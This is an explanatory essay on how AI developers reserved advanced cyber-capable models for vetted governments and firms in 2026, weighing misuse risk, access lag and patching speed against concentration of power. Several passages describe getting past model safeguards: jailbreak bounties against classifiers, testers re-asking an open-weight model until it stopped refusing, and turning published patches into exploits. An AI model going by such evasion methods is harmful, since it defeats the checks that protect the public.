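# Concentration of power when only states and chosen firms hold advanced defensive AI

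## Which AI capabilities are reserved, and for whom

During 2026, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, began reserving some of those models' capabilities for selected users. These users include governments, large technology companies, operators of power and water systems, and other organisations that pass a check. Everyone else gets a more guarded version of the model, gets it later, or temporarily gets no access. This practice is called restricted access and applies mainly to computer security. The best models now find software flaws that specialists overlooked for decades. This capability is called dual-use because it helps attackers exploit flaws as much as it helps defenders repair them. Developers say they restrict access so that defenders can repair the most important software before attackers have comparable tools.

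Defensive AI is any AI that people use to find and repair flaws, detect intrusions or analyse threats. The term describes a use rather than a type of model, because the same model can write an attack if given different instructions.

### How a model finds and repairs a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to gain access or cause damage. Most begin as ordinary mistakes. For example, a program may accept a message that states its own length, trust that figure, and write the message past the end of the memory reserved for it. A stranger who sends a false length can then overwrite other data. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses such a flaw to gain access. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines that have it installed. Attackers most prize zero-days. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) defines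 these as flaws previously unknown to the software's developers. Defenders have no patch to install against a zero-day because they don't yet know that the flaw exists.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model finds and repairs software flaws, using OpenAI's tool Codex Security as the example. The tool first builds a threat model of the program, roughly a map of where outside input enters and what an attacker would want to reach. It then follows the paths an attack could take, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch for a person to review. To confirm a flaw, the model produces an input that triggers it, and such an input is already the beginning of an exploit. An AI developer that blocks everything that looks like exploit-writing therefore also blocks part of ordinary repair work.

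The vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview made the subject urgent. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a component that countless programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and combined them to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

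Finding software flaws is now quicker than fixing them. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck was verifying the findings, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and getting patches written and installed.

Defenders also use models for their analytic capability, the ability to draw conclusions about people, groups or events from large bodies of data. A company's network continuously logs sign-ins, programs started and connections opened. One odd sign-in means little, but a sign-in at night from an unfamiliar device, followed by an administrative tool the employee has never used and then a large outgoing transfer, probably means an intruder. OpenAI lists this kind of analysis among the uses of GPT-5.5, which can help analysts connect such signals and draft rules for detecting them in future.

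The same operation works on records about people. An agency that holds phone locations, payments and messages for a whole city could ask a model which residents attended two particular meetings and have since been in touch with one another. This requires no exploit, and the access programmes don't reserve it. Their published tiers concern security work, and the filters on Anthropic's public models, discussed below, screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and the copying of the model itself. Such analysis is limited mainly by access to the records, which states and large firms already have.

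### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company checks the person making a request because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" reads the same whether the sender plans to repair the code or attack somebody who runs it. The company also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

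That spring OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions, for users who pass the highest level of checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But the variant's first users were to be vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and did not yet include US government agencies.

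In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber and, with it, three levels of access, and used one task to show how they differ. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix has worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a version scanner or similar help instead. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asks to run the exploit against a live address. The Trusted Access version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it, breaks into the test service and returns details of the system. OpenAI says even GPT-5.5-Cyber has safeguards against stealing credentials, deploying malicious software and attacking third parties. Approved users must protect their accounts with phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

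These levels differed in what they permitted users to do. OpenAI trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI has since expanded the programme and renamed its tiers. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that, under OpenAI's wider security initiative, Daybreak, the Blue tier gives approved defenders a general model with adjusted safeguards, while the Red tier gives them specialised models for riskier research. In September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. OpenAI said in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it would spend the money in the United States and abroad.

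### Project Glasswing and what followed it

Anthropic began with a smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own systems and open-source ones. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.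 Partners were to share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised to publish a report within 90 days.

The June expansion added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company chose organisations whose code could lead to catastrophe if an attacker got into it, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

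There is a good argument for choosing members this way. When Microsoft or the Linux maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, member or not, and the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the time of the expansion. But this helps only with software that a member maintains, and Anthropic itself expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced capabilities. About 200 organisations had them in June, at most one for every thousand that Anthropic expected to need them.

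Access has widened considerably since then. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, to which any security team can apply. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, all three tiers include the Mythos models but permit different work.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it permits | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
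| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development, building offensive tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access with a passport, a phone to take a live photograph and a paid subscription, and Anthropic aims to reply in two days. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices and show evidence of its security work. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Ordinary approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and a security firm needs a second approval to serve clients. Anthropic currently accepts only services and products in which those clients may not query the model themselves.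 At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference, among other things.

### One model in two versions

The June release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a company selling a model to the public while reserving some of its capabilities for selected partners. Both are the same underlying model. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse, screen requests to Fable 5. If they flag a request as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or a possible attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. The company lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and at first gave access to Glasswing partners. A US government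 directive temporarily cut off both models that June.

Both versions cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, so access to the restricted one depended on approval, not price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November successor from $8 and $40, about two thirds less than Mythos Preview cost in April.

How much the classifiers withhold depends on whether anyone can get round them. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours trying to do so without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards generally. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. Unlike most restricted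 technologies, the restricted model is already in public use, behind a filter. The developer can widen or narrow the filter without building a new model, and an outsider who gets past it temporarily has the restricted version.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During testing, it discovered two zero-days and combined them. OpenAI slowed the release in August to add safeguards. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company would keep the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, and OpenAI did so when it released Astra in early September. *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開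 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) described a release to some organisations for defensive uses only, with the advanced functions to open in stages through Daybreak.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and conceded that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from strengthening their own systems.

One of the promised stages came on 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it went first to a small number of approved customers. The software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6-Cyber*, lists its price as $20 and $100 per million tokens and notes that even members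 of Daybreak Red need further approval to use it.

On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic followed in November. In an essay on the 30th, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its classifiers, which had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Headlines conflated this pause with a separate decision in the same essay to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports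 that the training delay is meant to tighten security around the model's weights, the learned settings that make it work, and to improve its alignment. That delay keeps the new model from everyone, including Anthropic, whereas a pause on general release keeps a model only from the public. Amodei's quoted words leave open whether vetted organisations may have access in the meantime.

### How far outsiders are behind

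States and chosen firms have advanced defensive AI, while everyone else has strong models from which developers have withheld some functions. The worry about reserving AI is clearest in a more extreme case, where everyone else has nothing comparable. States and chosen firms could then repair their own systems and, if they wished, break into other people's, while others could do neither.

The closest case to exclusive access to an AI capability came in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that within about a month the institute had also tested GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10. With ten attempts each, a difference of one is not evidence that either model is better. By then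 OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards.

Anthropic's newest pair, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, again share one underlying model. In Anthropic's published results on a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. So outside the guarded subjects, the public has access to nearly all of the model's capability.

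Inside them the difference is large but uneven. Anyone can still ask a public model to review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. CyberScoop reported in June that customers using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a public model, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The product now runs on Mythos 5.2, so its customers get some of the restricted model's results without joining the programme. People without approval mainly lack the ability to write exploits, test them on live systems and rehearse a full attack. These are the functions attackers most want, but defenders sometimes need them too, for instance to show a sceptical software maker that a flaw is real.

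So as of December 2026, advanced defensive AI is not limited to states and chosen firms, though a single company can bring that situation nearer by deciding not to release its next model. Because companies control such decisions, Axios called selective access a new centre of power in cybersecurity in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI has written that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." The question is whether reserving them gives the holders lasting power over citizens, smaller firms and other countries, and whether the danger of misuse is great enough to justify it even so.

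## The case for restricting access to prevent misuse

The argument for restricting access has four premises:

1. Models that find and exploit software flaws could cause grave harm if attackers had them.
2. Attack and defence rely on the same skills, so a developer can't stop attackers by blocking certain tasks. It has to choose between users.
3. Restricting access delays attackers.
4. Defenders use the delay to repair enough software to leave people safer than an immediate general release would have.

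All four premises have to hold. If attackers get a comparable model just as soon, restriction only keeps good tools from honest people who lack approval. If defenders don't use the delay to fix flaws, attackers find the same flaws a few months later. Even when all four premises hold, they justify restriction only until attackers have a comparable model.

Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it expanded Project Glasswing in June. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also said that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards good enough for a general release. It paused new releases in November because it still lacked adequate safeguards.

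### How much harm attackers could do

A flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library, shows how far the damage could spread. Billions of devices use wolfSSL. When a device connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, which is digital proof that the site belongs to the bank. According to Anthropic, the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank or email site that looks legitimate to visitors. The maintainers of wolfSSL have since patched the flaw.

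Models also make attacks cheap to attempt. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed. One long attempt with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. That model didn't finish the attack, but an attacker who can pay for hundreds of attempts with a better model needs only one to succeed.

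It's less clear that attackers would use most of what such models find. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found more generally that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of recorded flaws. So the number of flaws a model finds is a poor measure of the danger.

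But VulnCheck counted flaws that defenders had found and reported, so its figure is weak evidence of what attackers would do if they had the model. With the model, they could pick their own targets and use flaws that nobody else had reported.

The simulated attacks are also limited because AISI's test networks have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A well-guarded network would be harder to break into. The evidence gives reason to expect more theft, fraud and outages, but it doesn't establish that a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic's estimate that an attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people doesn't cover how severe the harm would be, which could range from an afternoon without internet access to the loss of their savings.

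### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one more by luck than by policy.

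His best-known example concerns nuclear weapons. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, so individuals can't build one. If physicists had instead discovered that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery, even a tiny share of people willing to destroy a city would make city life impossible.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause devastation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the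 world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

On this argument, the risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each user of a dangerous tool independently has a one in 100,000 chance of using it for a disastrous attack. With 200 users, the chance of at least one such attack is about 0.2%. With a million users, it's above 99.99%. Even crude limits on the number of users reduce the risk, and vetting reduces it further if it removes the users most likely to attack.

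Today's hacking models are far from the threshold for devastation set by Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb, and software makers can repair the flaws that the models exploit. Because no similar repair would protect a city from the bomb, controls on it would have to last as long as anyone knew how to make it. The case for restricting a hacking model depends on a period of repair that eventually ends. Bostrom also acknowledges that policing and global governance strong enough to contain a black ball could make tyranny easier.

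### Testing whether attack and defence can be separated

A developer wouldn't need to vet buyers if it could sell a model's defensive capabilities without the offensive ones. How well it can separate the two depends on the tool.

Tools that find software flaws are the hardest defensive tools to separate from offensive ones. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks and wrote an exploit for one of them, which worked only in a test setting. Finding flaws is therefore easier than exploiting them, but training a model to find them seems to make it better at exploiting them too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Tabbit's summary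 of a VentureBeat article, the company expected the model to improve only at finding flaws, but it also got better at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for real vulnerabilities, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor.

Even an AI that only writes security patches can help attackers, because each patch shows where the flaw was. Open-source projects such as Firefox may publish a change to their code before the update reaches users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, see which check the patch adds, and work out what input the old version would have let through. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim had to click only once. Restricting access to the AI that wrote the patch wouldn't prevent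 this, because the attacker needs only the published patch and some other model.

An intrusion detector is much easier to share. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. An attacker could rehearse against a copy of a detector until it raised no alarm. But a good detector depends on records of what is normal for a particular bank or network, and outsiders usually don't have those. Wide access to detection therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers.

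Other tools identify people by matching phone numbers, addresses and times across records. A bank could use one to discover that a single person controls forty accounts involved in fraud, but someone else could use it to find out who has been meeting a journalist. Whether the search protects or harms people depends on who is searching for whom, and why. Vetting can keep the tool from a stalker, but it may leave access with the most powerful abusers, such as a police force or company that passes the vetting and then misuses it.

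Attack and defence are mostly inseparable in finding and fixing flaws, but detecting intrusions can mostly be separated from attack. Developers' products show that some separation is possible. The filter on Fable 5 leaves the public with a strong general model, and OpenAI's intermediate tier will write an exploit but will not run it against a live address. The risk of misuse is a good reason to restrict exploit writing, but a much weaker reason to withhold an entire model if a reliable filter is available.

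### Removing the skill before release

Such filters work only while the developer runs the model. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though often they hardly need to. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers simply asked again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received.

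Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, tried to limit the skill itself. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot compared this version with an unrestricted one on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the restricted one 81%.

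This is a real reduction, since the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can retry, and a model that succeeds 81% of the time is still very useful. According to Moonshot, whose account InternetUA also relays, the restricted model is still better at hacking than the previous version, even though Moonshot tried to weaken this ability.

One reason may be that exploitation relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another may be that the removal came too late to undo what the base model had already learned. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. A developer that filtered its data from the start might get a larger effect, but anyone with the weights could still train the missing skill back in at a fraction of the original cost, and defenders would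 lose the same skill as attackers.

Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid publishing weights that would raise the highest level of hacking ability available anywhere. Removing training material can serve that aim, but the Kimi result gives little reason to think it can replace restrictions on who uses the strongest models.

### The differential access framework

If tasks are difficult to separate, a developer needs some method for choosing users. A framework from 2025 sets one out under the name differential access. This means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. The framework has three approaches, which a developer can blend:

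- Under Promote Access, the developer spreads lower-risk capabilities widely, sometimes as open models, and may subsidise defenders who would otherwise not adopt them.
- Under Manage Access, it gives medium-risk capabilities to users it has checked, with different limits for different groups.
- Under Deny by Default, it gives the most dangerous capabilities only to a few defenders, under close monitoring. In the extreme case only the developer and governments have them.

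To decide on access, developers first rate the model's skill from 0 to 6 on a scale from AISI. A technical non-expert is at 1, a practitioner with three to ten years' experience is at 3, an expert is at 4, and a well-resourced state is at 6. Developers rate several areas separately and use the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

They then rate defenders on maturity, meaning how capably and securely an organisation could use the model, and on criticality, meaning how much others depend on it. An operating system maker rates high on both. A water utility may be critical but have hardly any security staff. A third group of organisations aren't critical themselves but can multiply the effect of security work elsewhere. Generally, the more dangerous the model, the more mature its users must be, though developers can give less mature organisations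 access with added support or controls.

The framework includes four example schemes:

| Approach | Who takes part | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Many start-ups and established security vendors | Early access and incentives to build products for critical infrastructure |
| Manage Access | Many vetted independent researchers | Monitored use of functions such as exploit writing, to improve open-source software |
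| Manage Access | A small group of major defenders | New capabilities for rapid work on flaws and threat detection |
| Deny by Default | Very few direct users | Simulated state-level attacks, which the model's operator carries out for other organisations |

The original Project Glasswing resembled the small group of major defenders. Anthropic's current Cyber Verification Program is closer to the scheme for vetted researchers. Under the last scheme, a hospital would not need to have the model to learn how a hostile state would break into its network, but it would have to let the operator, perhaps a government, attack its systems.

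The framework also warns against too much restriction. It describes an "offensive overhang", in which leading states and companies have advanced capabilities while most defenders don't. If one of those holders attacks, or someone steals its model, everyone else is less prepared than they would have been with access. Schools, water utilities and hospitals are especially exposed because they attract attackers and often can't afford even basic security tools. The framework therefore prioritizes suppliers whose work protects many others. This helps secure the software a school buys, but not the school's own badly configured server.

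Letting the highest score decide is cautious, but it can restrict a fairly safe function because the same model also has a dangerous one. A model that is excellent at writing exploits would count as dangerous even for a customer who only wants to detect intrusions. The framework lets developers lower a model's effective level with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It also allows more open access when open models already match the capability, which has now happened on some tasks.

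### How long restriction delays attackers

Attackers without access to a restricted model have to wait until they can freely use a comparable one, usually an open-weight model. This wait, measured from the restricted model's first use, is the access lag. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

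The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI. The hacking figures are more relevant here, but the shorter general lag suggests that the hacking lag could shrink.

The gap between open and restricted models also varies by task. On CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, Tabbit reports a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for the restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. By August, open models had caught up on at least one measure of finding flaws but were still well behind at exploiting them. Restriction delays attackers most in writing exploits, which developers still guard most closely.

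These estimates measure how quickly developers catch up by building their own models, not the effect of restriction. Open-weight models would probably trail somewhat behind closed ones even without restriction, but attackers could then use the closed model from the day of its release. The lag is therefore a reasonable estimate of the most time that restriction can gain from the day a model appears. Defenders may have longer if a company gives them private access to a model before releasing any version of it.

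An attacker who steals the weights, hijacks a partner's account or finds a working jailbreak no longer has to wait for access. This gives attackers a reason to target approved users, and each additional partner gives them another target. States with large budgets can also build their own models. Restriction therefore works better against criminals and small groups than against the best-resourced attackers.

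Some critics think this leaves little of the case for restricting access. The security newsletter Risky Business, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as meaning that nobody can any longer confine powerful offensive AI to well-meaning users. Low prices add to the problem. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about half as much as with the older Claude models it resembled.

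That is a strong objection to restrictions meant to last for years, but a weaker one to a delay of several months, which is worthwhile if defenders can do a lot in that time. Even open-weight developers have begun to want short delays. Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is long enough to test a model and fix some urgent flaws, but far too short for most repairs.

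### Whether defenders use the delay

Glasswing gave large software makers early access, and within about a month of its launch most partners had each found hundreds of critical or high-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them critical or high-severity. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also fixed the flaws it found. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

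Fixing flaws in open-source software has gone much less well. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck from Anthropic's public ledger. By 2 November, the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that had no recorded fix. The number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September.

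The ledger covers only flaws in open-source projects, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, so it leaves out repairs that Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products. The figure of 217 also depends on a status label in the ledger. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, across 680 projects. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) puts the dashboard's count of patched flaws at 421 in early September. By that measure, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months, rather than 15.

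Even by the larger figure, only 12% of the reported flaws have a patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) put the share in May at 6%, with 97 patches for 1,596 reports. The share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because reports arrived much faster than patches.

Some of those reports describe no real danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without the usual outside check, often because maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity, and have yet to assess the other nine. Claude's severity ratings are also too high. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers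 put 51.3% in those categories. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but these figures show that raw counts of AI findings exaggerate what defenders have gained.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the largest number, 37,966 findings, as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this outside review. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many other flaws that they lack the capacity to report. Until they report them, the company holds unrepaired flaws that a thief would value, much like the stockpiles that some states keep on purpose.

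The main obstacle is still the human work of checking and patching bugs. Companies can assign staff to their own code, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported, so an average based on finished patches would leave out most of the slow cases.

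A patch must then reach the machines that need it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Attackers move faster, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), which draws on data from the security firm Rapid7. Publishing a fix can therefore make the users who are slowest to install it less safe for a while, especially now that a model can turn the fix into an exploit for about $1,000.

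A simple calculation shows how the access lag and the speed of repair interact. It's illustrative and assumes that defenders know all the flaws at the start and close them at a steady proportional rate. If half of the open flaws disappear every h months, the share still open after t months is (1/2)^(t/h). The table gives the result for two speeds of repair:

| Patching half-life | Open after a three-month lag | Open after a six-month lag |
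|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

The Moody's median of 87 days is close to the faster case, although exploited flaws probably get more attention than others. Anthropic's open-source reports look closer to the slower case. About 1,500 reported flaws had no patch on 22 May, and maintainers patched 532 more by 2 November. Even if all 532 were among those 1,500, about 65% of the 1,500 would still have been open after more than five months, which implies a half-life of at least eight and a half months. False reports and duplicates never get a patch, so the half-life for genuine flaws may be shorter.

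New discoveries keep the backlog of unrepaired flaws from reaching zero. If defenders learn of 100 more flaws every month, the backlog eventually levels off at about 430 with a half-life of three months, or about 1,730 with a half-life of twelve months. Repairing the dangerous flaws early matters most, since attackers use only a small fraction of all flaws.

Restricting a model for longer does little to make up for slow repairs. After roughly six months, attackers will probably have a comparable open-weight model, and continued restriction then mainly burdens defenders who aren't approved to use the restricted one. Even if a developer could delay this to a year, 50% of the flaws would still be open if unrepaired flaws had a half-life of twelve months. With a half-life of three months, only 25% would be open after six months.

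## What counts as concentrated and entrenched power

Restricted access may keep benefiting the organisations that have it even after attackers get a comparable model. Critics call this a concentration of power, which can mean anything from a few months' lead over a competitor to permanent control of the world. The evidence needed depends on which meaning is intended.

### Power and domination

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can get their way despite resistance. It doesn't matter whether that ability comes from money, office, weapons or knowledge. Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition to AI in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance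 of others.

By this definition, a company that uses an AI model to repair its own software gains little power over anyone. The repairs mostly reduce other people's power over the company, since a blackmailer who can't get into its network has nothing to threaten it with. A police force gains much more power if it uses the same model to break into the phone of someone who refuses to unlock it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and other "neorepublicans" hold that people can be dominated even if nobody ever interferes with them. Enslaved people remain unfree even if their enslaver leaves them alone, because he could change his mind.

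Suppose a developer approves every security team that applies for its restricted model. It can still refuse or expel any team without giving a reason, and no other model would do the job. A count of refusals would be zero, but the developer has power in Weber's sense because it could turn a team away over the team's protests. It also dominates the teams in Pettit's sense, because nothing outside the developer controls how it uses that power.

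Now suppose the teams can appeal to an independent judge, who overturns any refusal that breaks published rules. The developer can still turn away a team that fails its security checks, however much the team objects, so it keeps much of its power. But it dominates the teams less, because it can no longer refuse them at will.

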